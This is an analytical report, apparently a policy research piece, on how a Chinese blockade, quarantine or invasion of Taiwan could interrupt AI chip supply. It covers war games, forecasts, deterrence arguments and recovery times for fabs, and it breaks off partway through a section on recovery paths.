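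Chips are also easier to move than almost anything else Taiwan makes. Cancian rejects small aircraft and improvised boats as a way to supply 23 million people because each carries so little, but notes that they suit light, valuable cargo. That includes packaged AI processors but not racks of servers, so in a leaky blockade Taiwanese firms might send out processors alone for assembly into servers elsewhere. This would work only while China was unwilling to shoot down aircraft.

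Incoming supplies could be the tighter limit. CSIS assumed that the fabs' raw materials are too light to be a problem. But DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, described a simulation in which a blockade of more than three months could halt the fabs because some chemicals and gases would reach their expiry dates. In a total blockade, the power would fail sooner. If American convoys kept the power on, a lack of usable chemicals could still halt the fabs, and a lack of spare parts might too.

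The government also might not protect the fabs' power supply, as CSIS assumed it would. A summary by the news aggregator AllMind describes another energy game in which Taiwan lost about half its grid capacity and had to choose between public services and chip production. This evidence is second-hand, but the choice is realistic. A government facing blackouts in hospitals and homes might cut power to the fabs well before electricity supply fell to 40%.

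All of these games are short compared with the delay the argument about AI requires. If exports stopped for 20 weeks and then recovered at once, the world would lose about five months of new chips. Chips already sold could keep adding to the compute in use for roughly that long. A cut-off lasting years would require something more, such as a prolonged or renewed conflict, or the loss of the fabs.

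### Games about chips

A few war games have focused on semiconductors. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2022) ran one on competition over Taiwan's chip industry, in which TSMC's output was disrupted for two months. The team playing China relied mostly on economic tools, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation*. It restricted Taiwan's agricultural exports and tourism, and bought stakes in TSMC and ASML. It used military force to support these moves or distract from them.

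*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) reports on an exercise at the research organisation RAND. Officials from the executive branch and Congress took part, along with companies that depend on chips. The paper concludes that the United States should respond together with its allies.

More recent exercises have mostly focused on political decisions. Szatkowski and Manea (2025) tested how European governments would handle a Taiwan crisis while Russia put pressure on Europe. The Schar Strategic Gaming Project's *Crisis Simulation* describes a simulation that George Mason University ran in 2026, which began with a quarantine and ended with a direct attack. The simulation was partly a teaching exercise for graduate students, so it adds little to CSIS's results.

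Discussion games like these are good for finding options that planners had overlooked, but they are a poor guide to how many wafers a fab would finish. Even CSIS's blockade model, the most detailed of the group, uses a simple rule to estimate chip output from the electricity supply and does not simulate the steps of making a wafer.

### What could happen to the fabs in an invasion

An invasion would cause all the shortages of a blockade and also put the fabs in physical danger. Resilinc, a supply-chain software company, quotes RAND's president, Jason Matheny, as saying that the fabs could end up under Chinese control or be destroyed. Analysts disagree about which outcome is more likely and about who would destroy the fabs.

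Some American writers have proposed that Taiwan threaten to demolish its own fabs to deter a Chinese invasion. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, find the threat hard to believe. They argue that Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons and would probably invade anyway. Demolition would also wreck Taiwan's economy, might damage morale, and would give the US one less reason to fight for the island. Supporters can reply that demolition is meant to deny China the chips, which it would do even if the threat failed to deter an invasion.

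Yadav and Reason think targeted sabotage of key equipment is more credible, though still a last resort. They see a hint of this in a remark by Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, that China would get no golden eggs if it seized the "golden hen". The remark could equally mean only that the fabs would fail without foreign support.

Evacuating the engineers would leave the buildings standing but remove much of the knowledge needed to run them. Taiwan would have to decide quickly which people were irreplaceable, get them out during a war and hope they were willing to return afterwards. Yadav and Reason think a large-scale evacuation is unlikely.

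Another option under debate is for a manufacturer to shut down its machines remotely from abroad. A supplier could achieve much the same more slowly by withdrawing its engineers, software updates and spare parts. According to Yadav and Reason, the most advanced lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them.

Accidental damage may deserve more weight than any of these plans. Missiles aimed at a port or power station could hit a fab or cut off its power. Yadav and Reason assume that the fabs survive the fighting, but accept that they might not.

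The cause of a fab shutdown, whether sabotage, a stray missile or a supplier disabling the machines, matters to AI developers outside China mainly because it affects how long repairs would take. The more important disagreement is about fabs that China captures in working order.

### Could China run captured fabs?

TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories "not operable". The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the factories depend on the US and its allies, which supports his claim. Collins and Erickson list what the factories need from abroad: British or American design software, Dutch lithography machines, and chemicals that come largely from a handful of Japanese suppliers.

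The staff are a further obstacle. Soldiers can keep engineers from leaving, but making them do precise work well is much harder. Collins and Erickson note that even a little deliberate carelessness could ruin a fab's output. Many of TSMC's executives are also American citizens or have children who are, and they might refuse to work for a company under Beijing's control.

On the other side of the argument, China would already have the machines, and some engineers would probably stay in their jobs, from need or fear. Yadav and Reason doubt that an occupied TSMC could remain at the cutting edge indefinitely, which leaves open that it could continue for a while or make older chips. They also doubt that sanctions would last, because sanctions would hurt the countries imposing them. Collins and Erickson share this worry. If the only alternative were a collapse in chip supply, governments and companies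 might prefer to keep servicing a Chinese-owned TSMC.

The effect on chip supply would therefore depend heavily on how China gained control. After an invasion, the fabs would face damaged infrastructure, missing staff and interrupted deliveries all at once, and foreign governments would be under strong pressure to stop their companies from supplying them. Leading-edge production would very probably stop, and restarting it would depend on decisions by the US, Dutch and Japanese governments as well as China's. Liu's statement is most convincing in this case, although he had an obvious interest in discouraging an attack.

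In *Silicon Hegemon*, a Chinese fund uses the pressure of a quarantine to buy 51% of TSMC, and no one fires on the plants. The plants keep their power, staff and equipment, and suppliers would lose money by breaking their contracts. Collins and Erickson call this scenario improbable, but it is the easiest way for China to take control and keep the newest processes running.

Beijing would then decide who received the chips. It might keep the best AI processors for Chinese companies, cutting off everyone else. Collins and Erickson think it could instead keep selling to American firms so that they would lobby Washington against a confrontation. In that case China would control the industry without any loss of supply, so the takeover would give no reason to expect a delay to AI.

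## Forecasts, intelligence assessments and deterrence arguments: how likely a conflict is

Estimates of how likely a war or blockade is rely on forecasters' judgement, surveys of experts, intelligence about Beijing's plans, and arguments about what deters it. China has never invaded or blockaded Taiwan's main island, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk.

### Forecasts that give a probability

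Anyone can enter a probability on the website Metaculus, which combines the entries into one figure. Its main question on an invasion is *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), and the companion question on a blockade is *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (Metaculus, 2023). RAND ran a similar platform, which has since closed. Its question *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* (2024) covered the following six months, and *Forecasted Questions* (RAND Forecasting Initiative) gives the result for the period that began in November 2025.

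A third platform, Good Judgment Open, covers smaller clashes in *Will there be a lethal confrontation* and *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2026). The second question concerns the Pratas Islands, a small Taiwanese outpost in the South China Sea. Two more figures are second-hand, from Improve the News, a site that collects public predictions. They appear in its *Metaculus* and *Will there be a cross-strait Taiwan military crisis*, the latter of which quotes the betting market Polymarket.

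| Forecast and date | Event | Deadline or period | Who | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| casens' question, November 2025 | Full-scale invasion | Before 2028 | 886 users | 10% |
| Same question on Metaculus, July 2025 | Full-scale invasion | Before 2030; before 2035 | Site users | 30%; 41% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale blockade | Before 2030; before 2035 | 90 users | 40%; 70% |
| Metaculus, quoted by Improve the News, May 2026 | Attack or blockade | During 2026 | Site users | 10% |
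| RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | 25 November 2025 to 25 May 2026 | Site users | 1% |
| Polymarket, quoted by Improve the News, April 2026 | Invasion | By 30 June 2026 | Traders | 2% |
| Good Judgment Open, January 2026 | Deadly clash between Taiwanese and Chinese forces | Before 1 October 2026 | Site users | 16% |
| Good Judgment Open, March 2026 | Taiwan accuses China of landing troops on the Pratas Islands | Before 1 January 2027 | Site users | 23% |

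Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as yearly rates. If an event has a chance p of happening within T years, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T). In July 2025, Metaculus users gave a 41% chance of an invasion before 2035, a period of about nine and a half years, so the rate is 1 − 0.59^(1/9.5), or 5.4% a year. Dividing 41% by 9.5 gives 4.3%, which is too low because an invasion can begin in a given year only if none has begun before.

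The annual risk need not be constant. The July figures imply about 7.6% a year until the end of 2029, then 3.4% a year for the next five years. By November, users had lowered their estimate of the chance of an invasion before 2028 from July's 20% to 10%, which is about 5% a year.

The platforms' estimates for an attack of any kind differ by a factor of about five. RAND's 1% in six months is about 2% a year, against Metaculus' 10% for 2026. The blockade question implies about 12% a year until 2030, but it had the same 90 participants and the same percentages in June and November 2025, so few people seem to have been updating their forecasts. Polymarket's 2% was for only two months, or about 11% a year. This probably exaggerates what traders believed, because betting against a very unlikely event ties up money for a tiny return, so prices near zero tend to stay too high. The newest Metaculus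 forecast for an invasion, from June 2026, had only 19 participants. In *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, they put the chance at 10% if Beijing gave up the option of force and 41% if it did not.

### Why the odds of an invasion understate the odds of a cut-off

In mid-2025 Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 30% and of a blockade at 40%. China would very probably blockade the island while invading it, so the two events overlap. The chance of at least one of them would be 40% if every invasion came with a blockade and 70% if the two never occurred together, so the invasion figure alone leaves out at least a quarter of the risk. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a review of published forecasts and scenarios, found that an invasion is "universally seen as less likely than a blockade".

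None of the forecasts in the table covers a quarantine alone, although a quarantine could also stop chip exports if airlines and insurers pulled out. In *Taiwan Strait Strategic Outlook 2026–2028*, the analyst Kamila Temirova considers a partial quarantine the most likely serious escalation in those years but gives no probability. Experts polled by the Council on Foreign Relations put the chance of a cross-strait crisis in 2026 at 50% or higher, but "crisis" is a much broader category, and most crises would leave the fabs running and the airports open.

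Many blockades would not cut off chips for long either, since American help restored Taiwan's electricity within weeks in some of CSIS's games. The chance of losing chips for years is therefore well below the chance of a blockade, and none of the platforms above has published a forecast of it.

### What surveys of experts add

Surveys reach better-informed people, but they mostly ask whether respondents agree with a statement. CSIS polled 64 former officials and academics in 2022 for *Survey Results*. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) questioned 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts for CSIS in late 2023. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 79 former US officials and China specialists. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, surveyed 447 people from 72 countries in late 2025 for *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues,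 2026).

| Survey | Statement | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2022 | An invasion is possible within ten years | 63% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2023 | If Beijing wants to coerce Taiwan, a quarantine of the main island is likely within five years | Taiwanese 71%; Americans just under half |
| Lin and colleagues, 2023 | If Beijing wants immediate unification, a blockade with heavy use of force is likely within five years | About 80% of both groups |
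| Lin and colleagues, 2023 | If Beijing wants immediate unification, an invasion is likely within five years | Taiwanese 77%; Americans slightly fewer |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | The risk of a US–China war over Taiwan in the next three years is higher than a year ago | 41% (24% said lower) |
| Aylward and colleagues, 2025 | China will try to take Taiwan by force within ten years | 70% |

The 70% in the last row is the share of respondents who agreed, not the chance of war. If, to use invented numbers, those respondents each put the chance at 55% and the rest put it at 20%, the average would be about 45%, close to Metaculus' 41% for a similar period. The trend is more informative than the level: agreement was 50% two years earlier and 65% one year earlier, though the respondents may not have been the same people each time.

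In the 2023 survey, experts expected Beijing to impose a quarantine if it wanted to punish Taiwan, and a blockade if it wanted to force unification immediately. Only 27% of the American experts and 17% of the Taiwanese experts thought China had the means to invade successfully, while 80% and 60% thought it had the means to impose a blockade. Most of the experts thought a blockade alone would not bring unification. China might then have to choose between giving up and escalating, and a third of the Taiwanese experts feared that a blockade would probably turn into an invasion.

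### The 2026 intelligence assessment and the 2027 goal

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes an annual threat summary on behalf of all US intelligence agencies. In March 2026, ODNI (2026) judged that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timetable for unification. It expected Beijing to spend 2026 working towards unification without a conflict. According to ODNI, Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be extremely difficult and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the US intervened. However, Beijing publicly links unification to its goal of "national rejuvenation" by 2049, the centenary of the PRC.

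US intelligence agencies have said that Xi ordered the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the PLA's centenary. William Burns, then CIA director, added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade, but many people took 2027 as a date for war. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) notes that the new assessment contradicts that interpretation.

News reports differ on whether the US intelligence assessment also contradicts the Pentagon's view. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) says the agencies seemed to retreat from a Pentagon projection that Beijing wanted to take the island as early as 2027. Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) says the Pentagon's view was that China was preparing to be able to win a war by that year. The Army Times version doesn't conflict with the assessment,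 since a government can prepare for a war it has no plan to start.

Jared McKinney of the US Air War College distinguishes constraints, which make Beijing unable to invade, from restraints, which make it unwilling. Both have kept it from invading so far. Meeting the 2027 goal would loosen the constraints, but would not by itself give China's leaders a reason to attack. In a 2023 survey by Lin and colleagues, only 13% of the American experts and 6% of the Taiwanese experts thought the date would affect Beijing's choice between a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion.

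The assessment is good evidence against a scheduled invasion in 2027, but it describes current plans, which could change, and the public version gives little of the reasoning. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, points out that the unclassified analysis covers only an invasion, so it leaves out the actions that forecasters consider more likely. The Washington Times (2026) accused the agencies of minimising the threat from China. The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?* quotes The Economist's concern that the agencies might have had a political reason to do so. The Economist nevertheless found growing agreement that a full-scale attack within the next 18 months was unlikely.

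### Events to late 2026

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Under Japanese law, such a threat could allow Japan's forces to help the US. China responded by cancelling flights and reimposing its ban on Japanese seafood. On 29 and 30 December the PLA held an exercise called Justice Mission 2025, which Temirova describes as the largest rehearsal yet for a blockade of Taiwan. She also records a Chinese incursion into the airspace over the Pratas Islands on 17 January 2026, the first confirmed violation of Taiwanese airspace in decades.

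Meanwhile Xi was removing his own senior commanders. After he dismissed the top general, Zhang Youxia, the Central Military Commission that runs the PLA had only two members left, Xi and Zhang Shengmin. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) thought an attack unlikely in those circumstances, but also considered that Xi may have dismissed Zhang Youxia because the general thought an early attack was infeasible. Amanda Hsiao, a China analyst quoted by Improve the News, said in March that the purges had in effect ruled out an invasion for at least two years. But in Lin and colleagues' survey of experts in December 2025, before Zhang Youxia's dismissal, only 13% thought the purges would prevent China from using significant force in the next two years, while 57% thought they had done major damage but would not prevent it.

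The diplomacy is similarly hard to interpret. When Trump visited Beijing in May, Xi warned him that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. The two leaders were talking regularly by September, which lowers the risk of a misunderstanding. But Trump had also held back arms for Taiwan. Even before that, in December 2025, 68% of the experts Lin and colleagues surveyed thought that Beijing saw the US as less committed to defending the island than a year earlier.

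The forecasts above range from roughly 2% to 12% a year for an attack or blockade, or 10% to 47% over five years. The lower half of that range is more plausible for the next year or two, because the PLA's command is in disarray and US intelligence sees no plan to invade. RAND's forecasters also had the advantage of answering the same question repeatedly and learning every six months whether they were right. The case for the lower half weakens from 2028, because the PLA may be better prepared, its new commanders may have settled in, and Taiwan will have just held a presidential election.

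### The silicon shield: who is deterred, and by what loss

Supporters of the silicon shield argue that dependence on Taiwan's chips deters China from attacking. An attack could deprive Chinese factories of chips they need. American dependence could also make the US more likely to defend the island.

The direct loss is credible in an invasion because the fabs would very probably stop without anyone having to carry out a threat. Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers is the real deterrent. If TSMC could make its chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, they write, China would have a reason to invade, since it could seize the fabs and reach the technological frontier at once.

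Even if China expected to lose access to advanced chips in a conflict, that loss might be too small to deter it. A German Marshall Fund study (2026) considers the economic, military, political and international harm a conflict might do to China, and losing chips is only part of the economic harm. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing wants unification regardless of any economic benefit and that Xi has tied his personal legacy to it. A shortage of processors alone would probably not deter a leader prepared to risk war with the United States.

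Taiwan's chip industry is weakest as a deterrent against a quarantine. China could let chip shipments through, so its own factories might lose very little. It could also watch how other governments reacted and call off the inspections if they did China too much harm.

### Does dependence on supply chains prevent wars?

In a statistical study published in 2026, Pham and Scholten found that trade deters military conflict, but that what countries trade matters more than how much. Goods that only one company or country can supply have the strongest effect, since a buyer cannot replace them by finding another seller or by seizing territory. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is an obvious counterexample to the older theory that countries avoid war when they trade a lot with each other. Pham and Scholten note that Russia redirected its energy exports afterwards with manageable disruption.

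This supports the idea that losing access to ASML's machines would matter to Beijing, but it is much weaker evidence that the loss would be enough to deter it. Countries that share the most specialised supply chains are often rich and allied, so they would seldom fight anyway, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of trade from that of friendship. There are also few historical cases of a major power depending on such a chain while claiming territory that contains part of it. Pham and Scholten accept that their mechanism shares some of the weaknesses of economic integration as a deterrent.

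The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A government that depends heavily on imports and expects to lose them may decide it is better to fight sooner. If Copeland is right, cutting China off from advanced chips could make war more likely without any change to the physical supply chain.

### Export controls and American reliance

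Export controls already deny China some of the chips it would otherwise lose if TSMC shut down. US rules keep the best AI processors from Chinese buyers, and Taiwan has its own controls. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators were considering in 2026 whether to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, to make advanced chips. An AI developer that no longer used TSMC would lose little from a shutdown.

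The rest of China's economy would still lose a great deal in a conflict. Chinese factories import Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and machinery, and export controls do not cover most of these. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs found that most conflict scenarios lead to sanctions on China, and that trade between China and the West would stop. Export controls therefore weaken the deterrent that comes from AI chips, but the wider economic deterrent remains.

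US dependence on Taiwan has grown. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply partners in Taiwan, and that OpenAI has TSMC make its first in-house chip. This could give Washington a reason to fight that has nothing to do with Taiwan's democracy. Beijing would have to take that into account, and ODNI lists the chance of US intervention among the factors China's leaders will weigh. In May 2026, the Economist Intelligence Unit, quoted by Improve the News, called the chance of US intervention the biggest deterrent to an invasion.

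The same dependence makes a conflict more dangerous if deterrence fails. If China blockaded Taiwan, the US might fight to protect its chip supply when it would otherwise have tried to negotiate. Dependence also lets Beijing put pressure on Washington without going to war, by threatening shipments. New fabs in Arizona would reduce both Beijing's leverage and the US's reason to intervene. Trump has said he expects the US to have half of chip manufacturing by 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Taiwanese investment there will make a meaningful difference in time for the AI race. For the next few years, then, American reliance probably does more to deter an invasion than to deter a quarantine, where US intervention is less certain.

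### AI rivalry as a motive for war

Competition over AI could give Beijing a new reason to act against Taiwan, either to capture the fabs or to deny their output to the United States. Capture is the less convincing motive, because the fabs would probably stop working if China seized them. The Council on Foreign Relations also argues that if China wanted TSMC for its AI industry, it would make little sense to wean that industry off Taiwanese suppliers.

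The Council's argument does not rule out China acting to deny chips to the US, however. If China learned to do without TSMC, shutting it down would do China less harm. Its leaders might accept that harm if they came to believe that AI was about to give the US a decisive and lasting advantage. A quarantine that stopped advanced processors from leaving for American customers might be enough, without an invasion, so this motive raises the risk of a quarantine or blockade more than the risk of an invasion.

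There are good reasons to doubt that Beijing would see it this way today. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is already in the US, so a cut-off would slow American companies without removing their lead in compute. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the American lead in AI is generally thought to be a matter of months, and that Chinese models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appeared to narrow it in mid-2026. If China is catching up, it has reason to wait. ODNI found that China was prioritizing a stable economic relationship with the US while reducing its own dependence in semiconductors and AI.

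These replies would be less persuasive if the gap widened or if AI began to bring large military gains. A blockade meant to stop an American breakthrough would also have to come before it, when AI was advancing fastest. A constant yearly rate like the one calculated above would then understate the risk in the last years before transformative AI.

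## Past disruptions and new factories: how long recovery takes

CSIS's longest blockade games stop after 20 weeks, too soon to show how quickly chip supplies would recover. Better evidence comes from plants shut down by earthquakes and power failures, and from companies that have built new plants. "Recovery" can mean that the first chips leave a plant, that output returns to its old level, or that a rival matches TSMC's technology. These can happen years apart, and much of the disagreement between estimates comes from confusing them.

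### Plants that stopped and restarted

| Disruption | Cause and output lost | Time to restart | Later effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, September 1999 | Power failed at the Hsinchu fabs for several days; they lost wafers in process and up to two weeks' output | Near full output in about two weeks | Memory-chip prices jumped briefly |
| Japanese earthquake, March 2011 | Damage closed Renesas' Naka plant, a main source of microcontrollers for cars | Under 3 months to first production; just over 6 to earlier supply levels | Carmakers in several countries cut production |
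| Global chip shortage, 2020–2022 | Demand outran capacity, although the industry sold a record number of chips in 2021 | About two years until most shortages eased | Carmakers built millions fewer vehicles |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | Machines stopped and TSMC scrapped some wafers | Over 70% of TSMC's machines within 10 hours, the rest within days | A loss of about NT$3 billion ($92 million) for TSMC |
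| Closure of the Strait of Hormuz, from March 2026 | Taiwan lost most of its Qatari gas and helium | Qatar's gas exports at 44% of their February level by October | Higher energy prices; AI chip shipments kept growing |

How fast the Taiwanese fabs recovered from the two earthquakes depended largely on electricity. In 1999 damage to the grid left Hsinchu without normal power for days, while in 2024 the grid largely kept working and TSMC reported no damage to its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. In June 2019 an outage of only 13 minutes at a memory-chip complex in Yokkaichi, Japan, disrupted production for about a month. When a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid in February 2021, Samsung had some warning before its Austin plant shut down, but the plant still took about six weeks to return to near-normal output.

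Naka is the closest of these cases to a fab damaged in a war. Renesas' customers and equipment suppliers sent up to 2,500 people a day to help with repairs, because carmakers could not build cars without Renesas' chips. After a war, many Taiwanese fabs would need that kind of help at once, from a limited number of specialists. Naka also made older chips, with simpler machines than those in Taiwan's advanced fabs.

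The chip shortage lasted longer than any of these repairs, although the world's factories kept running. Carmakers cancelled orders in early 2020, and chipmakers sold that capacity to electronics companies. When car sales recovered, there was little spare capacity, and worried buyers ordered more than they needed. AI companies would probably also over-order after a cut-off, so a fab could return to full output long before its customers had enough chips.

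### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and most commercial shipping soon stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The war hurt Taiwan as a buyer of Gulf gas. Miller reports in *Usines de puces électroniques* that Taiwan bought a third of its liquefied natural gas (LNG) from Qatar in 2025 and generated 48% of its electricity from gas.

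Despite its small gas reserve, Taiwan avoided an immediate crisis by buying elsewhere. In March, officials said they had secured supplies until mid-May (Tom's Hardware, *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week*). Miller adds that Taiwan had contracts for more American gas from June and could burn more coal. *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September* (Liu 2026) reported that in June the state oil company, CPC, expected Qatari gas to start arriving again in early September if the Strait of Hormuz reopened. The US then resumed large-scale attacks on Iran on 8 July.

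The risk of a helium shortage was harder to judge. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and machines, and about a third of the world's supply comes from Qatar. Hsiao (2026) found in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwan's chipmakers got nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Tom's Hardware described helium as the smaller worry because the US and Australia could supply it. Miller was more concerned and expected a shortage if Qatari exports stayed suspended beyond April, because a fab needs months to approve gas from a new supplier.

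Broadcom was still shipping Google's processors in large numbers in the third quarter, so whatever shortage followed did not stop AI chip shipments. This may be partly because chipmakers protect their most profitable products. A Bloomberg Economics analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected them to put AI chips ahead of cheaper components if helium ran short. AI chips might therefore be among the last products affected by a partial shortage.

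Taiwan could replace Qatari gas because ships from other countries could still reach its ports. A blockade would stop those ships, so the episode is weak evidence of how the fabs would cope with one. Qatar's experience is more relevant because it shows how an exporter recovers when a conflict closes its route to market.

Qatar's main gas complex, Ras Laffan, has run at reduced capacity since 2 March. Iranian missiles knocked out about 17% of the country's export capacity, and The Jakarta Post's *Middle East LNG industry remains hostage of Iran war* (2026) reports that repairs could take years. QatarEnergy, the state energy company, said it could restart production within weeks of the Strait of Hormuz reopening. In September, crude oil shipments through the strait were back to about 80% of their pre-war level, but Qatar's liquefied natural gas (LNG) exports were still below a quarter of their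 pre-war level.

In mid-October, ship-tracking data suggested that LNG shipments would fall to 0.6 million tonnes for the month. They reached 2.7 million, compared with nearly 6.2 million in February, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Hormuz LNG traffic hits highest in October since Iran war began*. Soha's *Xuất khẩu LNG của Qatar đạt mức cao nhất* (2026) reported that by late November satellite images showed signs of activity at nine of Ras Laffan's 14 production lines. Exports therefore recovered partially and unpredictably while the conflict continued. Taiwan's chips would have one advantage over Qatar's gas because they can be flown out.

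### How long a new fab takes

If the fabs were beyond repair, other countries would have to replace them. TSMC's two newest overseas plants show how long that takes in peacetime.

| Stage | Arizona, first fab (4 nm) | Kumamoto, first fab (12 nm and older) |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | May 2020 | November 2021 |
| Construction starts | April 2021 | April 2022 |
| Machines start to arrive | December 2022 | Late 2023 |
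| Volume production | Late 2024 | December 2024 |
| Total | About 4½ years | About 3 years |

Construction explains only part of the difference between the Arizona and Kumamoto factories. The Arizona building was ready for its first machines about 20 months after work began, much like Kumamoto's, but TSMC then needed two more years to reach volume production. In 2023 it postponed the opening, saying it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. The Kumamoto project was easier because it used older processes and had workers and suppliers who were used to making chips.

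Exyte, which designs and builds fabs, puts the average time to build one at 19 months in Taiwan and 38 months in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. In the US, permits and design take at least 14 months. Construction then takes 24 months, compared with 13 in Taiwan, where crews work around the clock. In a chip emergency, the US government could waive permits and pay for night shifts, which might save a year or more.

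Tool deliveries would be harder to speed up. CSET's *The US wants to get better at manufacturing chips*, an older article from a Georgetown University research centre, quotes ASML as saying that an EUV machine takes about two years from order to delivery. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts. ASML has sold roughly 300 since 2018 and now sells just under 50 a year. Yadav and Reason put TSMC's share of ASML's machines at half. If that share holds for EUV machines, replacing TSMC's would take about three years of ASML's entire EUV output. Companies could also move machines from other fabs, but those fabs would then make fewer chips.

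Staffing and yield depend on experience that a company cannot order from a supplier. TSMC's first American plant, WaferTech, set up in Washington state in the 1990s, took four years to start running normally, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs*. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, blamed problems with costs, people and culture. TSMC's Arizona plant did better once it was running. In October 2024 a TSMC executive said that its early yields were about four percentage points above those of comparable plants in Taiwan. That suggests TSMC can transfer its methods abroad, but it did so with help from Taiwan that a war could cut off.

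### SMIC and the loss of the best tools

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines, even though the United States restricted its access to American technology in December 2020. Analysts found such chips in 2022, and a Huawei phone with a more complex 7-nanometre processor went on sale in August 2023. TSMC had begun volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018, so SMIC was four or five years behind.

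The gap between SMIC and TSMC has since grown. SMIC has improved its 7-nanometre process, but TSMC has moved on to 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. SMIC still made advanced chips after losing access to the best tools, but the loss has made each further step slower and more expensive.

SMIC had advantages that a fab recovering from a war might lack. It could still buy older lithography machines and many other foreign tools for years after 2020, and one of its chief executives, Liang Mong-song, had been a senior engineer at TSMC and Samsung. Its yields are also uncertain, so the fact that it has made a 7-nanometre chip is weak evidence of how many it can make at a reasonable cost.

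AI developers could still use chips made with older processes. Yadav and Reason think that training a frontier model on them might cost 10 to 20 times as much, or less, and that government subsidies could make this viable. A developer might pay that much for one important model, but it could hardly run a whole business at that cost.

### Twenty months, a few years or a decade

Estimates of how long the world would take to recover from losing Taiwan's chip industry range from under two years to more than ten, and they rest on different assumptions.

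| Estimate | What counts as recovery | Tools | Engineers | Taiwanese inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 months | Rivals catch up with TSMC | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| A few years | Samsung or Intel makes AI chips in large numbers | Existing fabs at first, new ones later | Those of the rivals and chip designers | Implicitly still available |
| A decade or more | The industry regains the output and skills it had with Taiwan | New machines, with long waits | Taiwan's mostly unavailable | Lost, and years to replace |

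The 20-month estimate has no clear source. Yadav and Reason's report on safeguarding Taiwan's chip assets gives no recovery time and does not settle how hard it would be to replicate the equipment and expertise. Twenty months is close to Exyte's figure for how long it takes to build a fab in Taiwan, and might be enough for a rival with a working fab to start making a redesigned AI chip. Building a fab in the US usually takes longer than that, and matching TSMC's output would take longer still.

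American chip-policy specialists argued in a 2022 discussion that recovery would take a decade. They assumed that Taiwan's engineers would be unavailable, and that Samsung's and Intel's fabs would also stop because they rely on Taiwanese inputs. New fabs would take several years to build and years more to reach good yields. A decade is plausible on these assumptions, but they are severe. Some of TSMC's engineers already work abroad, others might escape, and governments would spend heavily to find substitutes for missing inputs. The estimate also predates TSMC's volume production in Arizona.

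Critics of the long estimates point out that Samsung and Intel are close behind TSMC. Yadav and Reason, relying on a 2022 source, put the United States one or two generations behind Taiwan. Recent TSMC generations have come two to three years apart, which would mean a lag of roughly two to six years. AI chips also do not always use the newest process. Nvidia's Blackwell processors use a 4-nanometre process, and Samsung and Intel already make chips with processes they describe as more advanced. Nvidia has switched foundries before, using Samsung to make its 2020 gaming processors.

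This objection is weak because it is based on technology rather than production volume. Nvidia would have to win capacity from Samsung's other customers, redesign its chips, order new photomasks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and then correct faults in early production. Even after that, Samsung would need new fabs to replace most of what TSMC had made, and investors might hesitate to pay for them if TSMC could return to the market. "A few years" is therefore the most convincing of the three estimates for restoring a substantial supply of AI chips, though a return to the earlier volume would take longer.

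### Three recovery paths

**Exports resume after a short quarantine.** If the fabs kept running, finished chips would pile up in Taiwan and leave when flights resumed. A six-week interruption would delay deliveries by about six weeks, but almost no output would be lost. Qatar's experience suggests carriers and insurers might return slowly if they feared another round of inspections, so exports might take from a few days to about three months to recover.

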